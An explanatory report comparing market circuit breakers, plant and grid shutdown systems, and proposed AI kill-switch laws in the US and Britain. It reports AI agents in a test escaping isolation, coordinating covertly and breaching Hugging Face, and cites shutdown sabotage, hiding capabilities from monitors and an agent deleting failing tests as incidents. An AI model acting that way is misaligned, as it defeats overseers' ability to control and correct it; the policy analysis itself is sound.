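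The two limits in China's circuit breaker were too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who needed cash had a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. In the United States, the first two limits are six points apart, and neither closes the market for the day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two days when the breaker halted trading, concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and added to volatility. But Chinese shares kept falling for weeks after the regulator dropped the breaker, so it was not the only cause of the decline.

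The American circuit breaker tripped on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, each time at Level 1, a fall of 7 percent. The S&P 500 never reached Level 2, but it closed down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 percent, below the level that had triggered the halt on three of the four days. Although the halts did not reverse the fall, they did not set off a rush to the next limit like the one in China.

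A working group of exchanges and other market firms reviewed the March halts and concluded that they had calmed trading without causing harm. The SEC drew on this review when it made the breaker permanent. The reviewers were partly judging their own system, and they had no similar days without a halt for comparison. Hui Chen, a finance professor quoted by MIT Sloan, questioned whether the market needed so many pauses during "a major fundamental shock". He and three colleagues built a model to study how a breaker affects trading before it trips.

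### The magnet effect

If investors expect trading to stop, some will sell early because they won't be able to sell during the halt. Their selling pushes the price down towards the limit and can cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect. It is the most serious criticism of circuit breakers, because it implies that a breaker can create some of the emergencies it is meant to contain.

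*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors disagree about how much shares are worth, and the optimists borrow money to buy more of them. An optimist with $100 might borrow another $100 and buy shares worth $200. While the market is open, she can sell some of them whenever the price falls and repay part of the loan, but during a halt she can't. If the shares lose more than half their value before she can trade again, she will owe more than she owns. She and the other optimists therefore have to reduce their debt before the halt by selling shares to the pessimists, who will buy only at a price they consider low enough.

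The economists compared this market with an identical one that has no breaker. With a breaker, share prices are generally lower, even on days when it doesn't trip, because investors know it might. As the price nears the limit, its swings widen, trading volume surges, and a sharp drop becomes more likely than an equally sharp rise. The wider swings make the price more likely to hit the limit. The published paper reports that market data support these predictions.

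The model does not imply that every circuit breaker is harmful. According to an earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), the effect on investors' welfare depends on why they trade. A halt blocks useful transactions if they trade mainly to pass risks to people who can bear them better, but it may save them from losses if they are mostly speculating on mistaken beliefs. The model can't be used to tell which motive dominates on a given day.

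Some economists have proposed changing the trigger. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical paper, finds that a halt would attract prices less if it depended on how widely the price swings instead of how far it has fallen. Others would let officials decide when to stop trading, so that nobody could sell just ahead of a known limit. Both ideas would lose some of the simplicity that makes the present rule workable. The exchanges would first have to agree on how to measure price swings, and officials could take time to decide and come under pressure from firms that stand to lose money.

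### What studies of real markets have found

Outside the models, the evidence on the magnet effect is mixed. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, list 33 empirical studies, of which 21 find the effect and 12 do not. The studies in their list divide as follows:

| Studies | Found the effect | Did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 19 | 9 |
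| Futures and commodities | 2 | 3 |
| Using prices from within the day | 14 | 7 |
| Using only end-of-day prices | 7 | 5 |

End-of-day prices show whether a share hit its limit but not how it got there, so they are poor at detecting a rush to sell. Studies with more detailed data find this rush somewhat more often, so it is probably not just a product of crude data. But most of the 33 studies concern daily price limits on single stocks, often in Asia, where investors may be unable to trade a share that hits its limit at a better price until the next day, so they are weaker evidence about a 15-minute halt of the whole American market.

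Goldstein and Kavajecz studied October 27, 1997, when the American breaker tripped for the first time and its limits were still set in points. They found an unusual concentration of cancelled buy orders in the nine minutes before the Dow approached its limit. This is consistent with the magnet effect, but buyers also withdraw in crashes when no limit is near. For the Chinese halts of 2016, Wong and colleagues found a magnet effect in detailed data from the Shanghai and Shenzhen markets. Hao did not find one using a method that compares changes between groups, which should remove some of the influence of the general panic.

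It is hard to tell whether an approaching halt speeds up a fall, because a price close to its limit has usually been falling fast already and may keep falling for the same reason. Brogaard and Roshak tried to get around this by comparing the price movements of the 2,000 largest American stocks before and after single-stock breakers were introduced in 2010, with stocks not yet subject to the limits as a control group. They found that traders held back near the limit, as if to avoid tripping it. Hautsch and Horvath, however, found a magnet effect in Nasdaq stocks between 2010 and 2014, with traders rushing to trade before a halt and pushing the price towards the limit.

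A few studies even find that price limits push prices away. Arak and Cook examined US Treasury bond futures on mornings after a large overnight move. After separating the effect of the limit from that of news, they found that prices tended to reverse, and more strongly the closer they were to the limit. One possible reason is that futures traders can often still sell a similar contract during a halt, so they have less need to rush to sell before it.

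Defenders of circuit breakers can say that the magnet effect is unproven for the kind of halt the United States uses, and that market-wide breakers there have tripped on only five days since 1988. Critics can answer that most studies of shares find the effect. If it exists, it is probably weaker for shorter halts, since traders have much less to fear from being locked in for 15 minutes than overnight.

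### Markets that stay open

A halt in one market leaves traders free to use any other that stays open, and if the same share trades elsewhere, orders move there. On May 6, 2010, the NYSE automatically slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving too fast, while other exchanges carried on. CME's Duffy testified that sellers' orders then went to electronic venues with fewer buyers, where they pushed prices down further. CME competes for trading business and was defending its own conduct, but Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* quotes the head of the SEC as also saying that differing rules across exchanges had made the disruption worse.

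When trading halts in one market but continues in a related one, such as the market for a fund or a futures contract, the open market loses part of the information it uses to set prices. Funds had this problem in August 2015, though mostly because of late openings rather than halts. One safeguard can also interfere with another. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that hit their individual upper price limits during a market collapse. On one measure, those limits' pull on prices was six times as strong when the market index came within 3 percent of triggering a market-wide halt.

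The usual remedy, which the Brady report recommended, is to stop all related markets together. CME halts its stock index futures whenever the main stock market halts, even if the futures have not reached their own limit. This prevents sellers from moving to the futures market, but it also removes the alternative market that may keep futures traders from rushing to sell. A very short pause avoids much of this dilemma. CME's five-second stop in 2010 applied only to futures, and the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 began to recover soon after the futures did.

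### Which faults a halt has helped with

Halts have worked best when buyers were temporarily scarce. In 1991 the economists Greenwald and Stein argued that interrupting trade can do more good than harm when a sudden mass of orders is moving the price. The shares are then still worth about as much as before, and buyers will return once they have had time to see this. The five-second pause of 2010 fits their argument well. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked, but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

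A halt can do much less against bad news. In March 2020 investors were learning that much of the world economy would shut down, and no pause could restore shares to their February value. A halt may still give brokers and investors some time, but a lower price is then the correct result, and opponents argue that the halt only delays it. The American halts of 2020 do not appear to have done serious harm, while the Chinese halts of 2016 probably did, because sellers risked being locked in for the rest of the day if prices hit the second limit.

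Faulty software at a single firm may never trip a market-wide circuit breaker. Knight's erroneous trades were spread over 154 stocks and included both purchases and sales, so they were unlikely to move the S&P 500 by 7 percent. An automatic limit on Knight's own orders could have stopped the errors almost immediately.

The market-wide breaker also does not protect against a decline spread over several days, because its reference price resets every night. On April 3 and 4, 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the S&P 500 fell 4.8 percent and then 6.0 percent, losing more than a tenth of its value without triggering the breaker.

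## How industrial plants and power grids shut themselves down

Engineers can test a chemical plant's shutdown system while the plant is idle, and they can estimate how often each component will fail. Designers can therefore set limits in advance on how often the system fails to stop a real danger and how often it shuts the plant down unnecessarily. The evidence on trading halts is thin, partly because nobody can crash a stock market to test its circuit breaker.

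Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out how to do this. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, lists both among its technical standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the first edition of IEC 61511 unchanged, and the IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) is the second edition.

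### The safety instrumented system

A safety instrumented system is a plant's automatic shutdown system. Its sensors measure conditions such as pressure. A logic solver, often a small computer, compares the readings with fixed limits. If a reading passes its limit, the logic solver operates a final element, typically a valve that cuts off a flow.

The plant also has an ordinary control system for day-to-day operation. It might adjust the feed of chemicals every second to hold a reactor at 10 bar (about ten times atmospheric pressure). The safety system does not change the feed until the pressure reaches, say, 12 bar, and then it shuts the feed off completely.

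IEC 61511 generally requires a plant's safety system to be separate from its ordinary control system, because a fault in the control system may cause the emergency. Suppose both systems use the same pressure sensor and it sticks at 10 bar. The control system may keep adding feed while the real pressure climbs, and the safety system will not trip because it also reads 10 bar. A designer may share a sensor this way only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

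The standard also calls for a manual stop, such as a red button, that works without the logic solver, so a frozen computer can't disable it. After a shutdown, the plant must stay in its safe state until someone resets the system. Many shutdown valves need power to stay open, so they close when it fails. If equipment would not fail safely without power, the designer must provide backup power and a way to detect the loss.

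### Process safety time

Plant engineers call their version of time to harm **process safety time**. *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a paper by the safety consultancy Primatech, gives the standard's definition as the time between a failure in the process or its ordinary controls and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety system did not act. This time is measured from the failure itself rather than from the first detectable sign.

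In a hypothetical reactor that runs at 10 bar, the cooling fails and the pressure immediately starts rising by 0.1 bar a second. The vessel may burst at 16 bar, so the process safety time is 60 seconds. The pressure reaches the 12-bar limit after 20 seconds. The sensor and logic solver then take 1 second, and the feed valve takes another 9 seconds to close. The chemicals already inside keep reacting for another 15 seconds. The pressure therefore stops rising 45 seconds after the failure, at no more than 14.5 bar.

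With a limit of 14 bar, the same sequence would take 65 seconds and the vessel could burst. A limit of 10.5 bar would leave more time, but a brief fluctuation of half a bar would shut down the plant. An operator who needed 30 seconds to respond to an alarm at 12 bar would be too late.

Some processes change slowly enough for a person to decide whether to shut them down. When safety depends on an operator responding to an alarm about a dangerous fault in the safety system, IEC 61511 treats the alarm as part of that system, so it must be independent of the ordinary controls. The standard's second edition also calls for a study of human error if a plant's risk calculation assumes that an operator's action reduces a risk more than tenfold. This is stricter than just requiring a human in the loop, because the plant has to justify how reliable it expects that person to be.

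### How sensors vote

A sensor can miss a real danger or signal a false one, so plants often install several and use a voting rule to decide when to shut down. A one-out-of-two system shuts down the plant if either sensor signals danger, while a two-out-of-three system requires signals from at least two of its three sensors.

Suppose that each sensor misses a real danger 1 time in 100 and gives a false signal 2 times in 100 when nothing is wrong, and that the sensors fail independently. A two-out-of-three system then misses the danger only if at least two sensors miss it. There are three possible pairs, and all three sensors may also fail together:

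*3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000298*

That is about 0.03 percent. The same method gives the other figures:

| Arrangement | Misses a real danger | Trips falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 2% |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Two out of two | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |

Either arrangement of two sensors reduces one kind of error and roughly doubles the other. A two-out-of-three system reduces both, missing about 34 times fewer dangers than a single sensor and causing about 17 times fewer false trips. The one-out-of-two system misses the fewest dangers, and a plant that can restart cheaply might prefer it. A refinery that loses days of production after each false trip has good reason to pay for the third sensor. IEC 61511 requires designers to state the highest rate of false trips they will accept, so they have to make this choice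 explicitly.

The voting figures apply only to the sensors. If all three control a single valve that sticks 1 time in 100, the whole system still fails slightly more than 1 time in 100. A second valve on the same pipe would help, since closing either one stops the flow.

### Faults that the sensors share

The calculation above depends on the sensors failing independently. If a technician calibrates all three with the same faulty instrument, they may all read low. Engineers call this a common cause failure, where one event makes several devices fail at once.

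If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects all three, then all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time. The remaining, independent failures add about 0.024 percent, so the two-out-of-three system misses a danger about 0.12 percent of the time, about four times the earlier figure. Adding more sensors of the same kind could not bring that rate below 0.1 percent. If every miss came from a shared cause, three sensors would be no better than one.

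It therefore helps to use sensors that work in different ways. A pressure sensor and a temperature sensor can both show that a reactor is overheating, and residue that blocks the pressure sensor's pipe may not affect the temperature sensor. IEC 61511 requires designers to look for faults shared by the ordinary controls and the safety system, and by the safety system and mechanical protection such as relief valves. Primatech notes that even a backup controller that is always running does not count as independent of the main controller, because the same fault can disable both. Several AI monitors that run on one model may likewise all overlook the same behaviour of an AI agent.

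A shutdown valve may stay open for years and have rusted in place by the time the plant needs it. The standard calls for periodic proof tests to find such hidden faults. If a valve gets stuck six months before the next test, the plant goes without that protection until then, so the interval between tests affects how reliable the system is.

### Why some plants must stop in steps

Switching everything off at once can be dangerous, though closing one valve may be the right first step. If an overheating chemical reactor's emergency stop also cut power to the stirrer and the remaining cooling pumps, the chemicals would keep reacting with less cooling. A safer sequence stops the feed, keeps the cooling and stirring running until the reaction dies down, and then lowers the pressure.

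IEC 61511 allows for the possibility that a plant may have to pass through several intermediate safe states, some of which remain safe only while someone or something keeps controlling the process. Designers must also look for stops that are safe individually but dangerous in combination. For example, a flare can burn off the gas vented by one vessel, but ten vessels venting at the same time may send it more gas than it can handle.

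Perez writes that machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power. American workplace law similarly provides for a safe and orderly shutdown, even when a court halts an operation because it puts workers in imminent danger. An order to stop an AI system that controls a process would need the same provision, so that a fallback can take over before the system stops.

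### How a power grid protects itself

Power grids rely on many local devices rather than one central shutdown system. A protective relay measures the voltage and current on a power line. If the readings indicate a short circuit, the relay opens a circuit breaker (here an actual electrical switch) within a fraction of a second, without needing approval from anyone in a control room. This keeps the fault from damaging equipment or spreading.

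One common type of relay divides a line's voltage by its current. A line might normally have a voltage of 200 kilovolts and carry 1 kiloampere, which gives 200 ohms. During a short circuit, the voltage collapses and the current surges, so the result may be only 10 ohms, and a relay set to trip below 60 ohms will disconnect the line. But if the grid is badly strained, the voltage might sag to 180 kilovolts while the current rises to 3.6 kiloamperes. That gives 50 ohms, so the relay disconnects the line even though there is no short circuit.

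When a power line disconnects, demand stays the same, so the remaining lines have to carry more. Suppose three lines each carry 300 megawatts into a city and each can carry up to 400. If one line trips, the other two have to carry 450 megawatts each. When one of those trips from the overload, the last line would have to carry all 900, so its relay disconnects it too. The city loses power because each relay protected its own line.

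Operators can interrupt such a cascade by load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to keep the others supplied. In the example, disconnecting 150 megawatts of demand after the first line trips would leave 375 megawatts on each remaining line, which is within the limit. Load shedding is closer to throttling than to a kill switch, since most of the system keeps running.

Automatic load shedding usually depends on the grid's frequency, which in North America is normally 60 cycles per second. When customers use more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Relays then disconnect one group of customers at, say, 59.5 cycles per second and another at 59.2. They have to act before the frequency drops so low that power plants disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which would make the shortage worse. A sudden loss of demand raises the frequency,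 as when large data centres switch to their own backup power during a disturbance.

### The blackout of August 2003

Protective trips helped turn a local problem in Ohio into one of the largest blackouts in North American history. On August 14, 2003, high-voltage lines there touched trees and failed. According to Modern Power Systems, a joint task force appointed by the American and Canadian governments found that the prescribed responses to the overloads, which included adjusting power plants and temporarily cutting off some customers, did not happen. The power then moved to other lines that were not prepared for it, which shut down too.

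According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the outage was manageable until shortly after 4 p.m. The utility FirstEnergy might have prevented the wider blackout by cutting demand around Cleveland and Akron. At 4:06 p.m., after an important transmission line failed, the outages began to spread uncontrollably. Within seven minutes they had reached much of the northeastern United States and Canada, and 263 power plants had shut down.

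Investigators also found that some relays had disconnected lines after readings that looked like short circuits when there were none, according to the Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20*. These relays worked as set, but for the grid as a whole their trips were false, and they came when losing more lines was most dangerous. Voting sensors would not have helped much, because they would all have measured the same low voltage and high current. To prevent the trips, engineers would have had to change the relay settings or reduce the load earlier.

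Frequency-based load shedding could not have solved the problem in its early stages, because northern Ohio was still connected to the rest of the eastern grid and an overload in one area barely changes the frequency of such a large network. The warning signs were low voltages and overloaded lines. A voltage-based trigger could have responded to them, as could an operator willing to black out some customers to protect the others.

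The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Some places had no electricity for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Local protective measures added to a wider problem, as in the flash crash of May 2010, but the damage was far greater because a blackout is not a harmless safe state.

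### The attack on a plant's safety system

In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to target the safety controllers in the shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes this as the first attack designed to allow physical damage, environmental harm and loss of life if a plant was running in an unsafe condition. The US government has attributed the malware to a Russian government research institute.

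The attackers moved through the company's office and industrial networks to the safety system and gained complete remote control of it. They could have disabled the shutdown system or made it act unsafely. But the malware contained errors, and several safety controllers detected an anomaly. The plant shut down automatically, and an investigation then uncovered the attack.

The shutdown protected the plant, but partly by luck. If the malware had been better written, the plant might have kept running without its last automatic defence, and the staff might not have known. The attackers also returned after the August attack to collect information on how the company had responded. An apparent false trip therefore deserves a proper investigation before the plant restarts.

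The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks and their controllers in locked cabinets. If other systems need data from the safety systems, the data should travel through a one-way link. The second edition of IEC 61511, published the year before the attack, added a requirement to assess the security of the safety system. Both measures also help keep an AI agent that gets into a company's office network from reaching the shutdown system and switching it off.

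### Keeping AI out of the safety function

Official guidance on AI in industrial plants builds on the same separation. In 2025, CISA and its partner agencies advised against letting language models make safety decisions, partly because AI can invent plausible but false readings and lose accuracy as a plant changes. It may also respond too slowly for industrial control. The agencies added that engineers often find it hard to explain a model's output, which makes faults harder to correct, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure.

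The guidance does not ban all AI in safety equipment. It defines AI broadly enough to include some conventional safety instrumented systems, which follow fixed rules. The small predictive models in some controllers fall between these systems and language models, and the agencies do not specify how far such a model may take part in a shutdown. On a cautious reading, a model may raise an alarm or recommend a stop, but a separate system with fixed limits controls the shutdown.

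CISA warns that when AI influences a plant's controls, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It advises operators to set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant falls back to a system without AI. It also advises them to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their emergency procedures, and to negotiate contracts with equipment suppliers that let operators control when AI features are on or off. The guidance is voluntary, so plants don't have to follow it unless a law or standard imposes the same duties.

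A separate safety system can act without establishing whether the AI is at fault. If the pressure reaches 12 bar, the valve closes, whether the cause is a bad AI decision or a broken pump. But the system responds only to dangers that its designers anticipated and its sensors can measure. An AI that gradually wears out a compressor by running it too hard may never push a reading past its limit.

The AI can also make the safety system less adequate by causing emergencies more often. Suppose the safety system fails in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies. If there is one emergency every ten years, the system will fail about once every 10,000 years. If a new AI controller causes ten emergencies a year, the system will fail about once every 100 years, even though the system itself is no worse. Most of those emergencies would end in a successful shutdown, which managers could easily mistake for proof that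 the arrangement is safe.

Under the second edition of IEC 61511, plants must have procedures for identifying changes that affect what the safety system has to do. Primatech gives a redesign of the ordinary control system as an example. Installing an AI controller would surely qualify, and engineers would then have to check whether the old calculations still hold. Retraining the AI later could have the same effect, but it would be easier to overlook because no equipment would change.

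## Shutdown and slowdown rules proposed for AI, compared with market rules

A plant's shutdown system acts when a pressure reading crosses a fixed limit. Lawmakers have no comparable reading for dangerous AI systems, so the main proposals in the United States and Britain leave the decision to stop one to a senior member of the government. Neither proposal was in force in December 2026.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

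The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, order AI developers to slow or stop their systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), presents it as a response to the Hugging Face breach and to the government's awkward use of an export law against Anthropic's models.

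The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others through an online service or programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and then every year.

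These conditions cover the largest AI developers but exclude most of the AI used in infrastructure. A power company that runs a frontier model only for its own staff does not offer it to others, and the small predictive model in a substation controller costs far less than $100 million. A new developer that launched a $300 million model in January and sold $2 billion worth of access that year would stay outside the rules until the following January. The compute threshold also shifts with prices. If cloud prices halved, a training run that cost $150 million would cost $75 million to repeat, and the bill does not specify which figure counts.

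A covered company would need the technical ability to stop inference (running the trained model to produce outputs), end users' access, suspend an account or pattern of use that poses a risk, and shut the system down. It would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated set of measures, including throttling the model's speed, its users' access or its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Lieu's office describes the bill as requiring developers to be able to throttle their systems, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider throttling. The Secretary also only has to consider the fallback to an earlier version,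 which would probably be the most important measure for a water company whose operations depended on the model.

### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary may give an order only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. Any of these would count:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interferes with it.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
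- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- People lose control of the system, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the harm threshold is numerical, and it may take weeks to establish that damage has reached $100 million. Loss of control is the broadest category. The bill gives examples, such as a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but does not limit the definition to them.

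If a programmer tells an AI agent to make software pass its tests and the agent deletes the failing test, it has pursued a goal that nobody intended, which on a literal reading is a covered incident. The definition would therefore give the Secretary legal grounds to act against almost any widely used model, although the bill requires any order to be proportionate and no sensible official would shut down a model over a deleted test. A market regulator would have similar freedom if its circuit breaker tripped whenever prices fell 0.1 percent and an official then chose which falls justified halting trading.

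The four kinds of incident do not clearly include human misuse, such as a person finding a way around a model's safeguards. According to Perez, the government justified its directive in June by citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, while Anthropic argued that nobody had shown any harm. The bill might therefore not have authorised a stop in this case, one of the two that its sponsors cite.

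Some supporters also describe the bill as stronger than it is. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised it for letting the government act when a system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. A credible risk is enough for the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rules, but an emergency order requires an incident that has already happened. Concealment or loss of control could count as such an incident even if no one has been hurt.

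### Would the July 2026 breach have counted?

The bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. A laboratory may put a model in charge of a simulated power station to see whether it disobeys instructions. The exclusion is sensible because developers would have a reason to test less if each act of disobedience counted as an incident.

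The Hugging Face breach grew out of a test in July, when OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to carry out cyber attacks and had reduced their safeguards to do so. Perez writes that some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to communicate and set up their own message board. They broke out to the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems.

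OpenAI could argue that the agents were in a structured test throughout. The Secretary could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that nobody controlled the environment once the agents had reached the internet. Hugging Face's servers were real, and the company had not volunteered for a test.

The Secretary has the better argument, but the bill's wording is ambiguous. Only the definition of red-teaming mentions a controlled environment. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could claim that a badly contained test still counts as structured testing. The sponsors plainly want the bill to cover the breach, and they could fix this by excluding only incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment.

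Even with that change, an order would have come too late in July. OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Before then, the Secretary would not have known which company to give the order to.

### The order, the appeal and the penalties

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. After receiving the order, the company must, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and its operating records, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA checks compliance by an audit or inspection, and the Secretary reports the incident to Congress. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no condition for a restart.

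The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who made the decision, to reconsider the order, which stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal, so the company might wait up to a week after the order for an answer. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The power company that has lost its software has no right of appeal.

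A company that violates an emergency order risks a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty would be more than 14 times its daily revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to shut down its main product. The bill lets the Attorney General seek a court order in such cases.

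One exemption in the bill could weaken the duty to have a working switch. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If the switch failed in an emergency, the company could argue that it had not committed a violation because it repaired the switch two weeks later. The bill does not explicitly require any test of the switch, such as the proof tests done on a plant's shutdown valves.

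The House referred the bill to a committee. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Perez wrote in October 2026 that Congress had not passed any law on stopping AI systems.

### Britain's last-resort clause

The British proposal began as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled it as new clause 12 (NC12). Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported in May 2026 that 11 MPs and ControlAI, a group campaigning for stricter AI regulation, supported the amendment. The government did not endorse it.

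*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State the power to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach or failure in an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure.

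Suppose an AI agent in a London data centre breaks into a hospital group's network. The minister could act before any patient came to harm and would not need to establish whether a person had directed the agent, because the clause covers both autonomous and human-directed attacks. The clause also has no exception for tests. These are advantages over the American bill, but the clause's standard is vaguer, so two ministers could disagree about whether the same break-in created a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe.

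The clause covers preparation more fully. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, set up a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before they could resume. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in each House.

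Under NC12, an operator could ask the High Court to vary or cancel the minister's enforcement action, or to award compensation for it. Such action includes closing premises when the minister suspects an offence. This right does not expressly apply to the original shutdown order, which an operator would presumably have to challenge through ordinary judicial review.

The Commons debated NC12 and many other amendments on June 16, 2026, according to the official record, Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The clause was not added to the bill. Amendments without the government's support had little chance that day. One of them, which would have required a strategy on foreign technology, lost by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

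Three members of the House of Lords then tabled a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It covers companies that provide AI systems on a large scale as well as data centre operators, and adds prison terms of up to two years for those that fail to prepare as required. The new paragraph on prison terms changed the numbering, but the cross-references were not updated, so the duty to tell a company about its right to go to court refers to the paragraph on penalties instead of the one on the minister's powers. The error is easy to correct, but in an emergency it could have caused a legal dispute over whether the right existed.

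During the autumn, the UK government rejected a kill switch for AI but continued to consider other controls. On September 4, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. A week later, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026) relayed a BBC report that the government had rejected the emergency switch. In October, ministers announced that they would look for ways to strengthen the cyber bill against AI risks, including the reporting of near misses, according to *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (HSF Kramer, 2026).

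Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a government amendment of October 19 as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent a repeat. The Lords added an AI clause to the bill, and MPs debated it in late November. Miller, in *Cyber security*, says this clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller makes a fair point that nobody can lose oversight they never had, though his company sells monitoring of AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules.

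Sobel has also planned a separate AI Security Bill. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* cites the BBC as saying the bill would in effect halt the development of superintelligent AI. Unlike NC12, which concerns systems already running, the bill deals with which systems companies may build.

### What existing law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Perez quotes it, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk uses include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The EU has postponed the duties for these uses until December 2, 2027.

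Article 14 gives the power to stop a system to the people who oversee it. Unlike the American and British proposals, it also mentions the safe state. For a chemical plant, that should rule out a button that simply cuts the power. But Perez points out that the law is rarely detailed enough to settle who may press the button, when they may press it, and who is responsible if nobody presses it in time. Engineers will have to work out most of this from technical standards or their existing safety rules.

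In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that a law aimed at the largest models could create a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which, like SB 1047, uses a threshold of $100 million.

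Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who deploys AI that controls critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. This is consistent with Perez's broader finding that state AI laws impose duties to assess, report or disclose but do not give anyone the power to interrupt a system. A federal executive order of June 2026 on AI innovation and security recognises the risks of advanced models and agents, but it does not name an official who may halt one, and it expressly avoids creating a system of government approval before release.

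Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. The count depends on which instruments Perez chose, and it gives a short guideline the same weight as a major law. It also leaves out general powers that governments can apply to AI, such as the export controls that the United States used in June. Governments can therefore do more than the survey suggests, but those powers were not designed for stopping AI.

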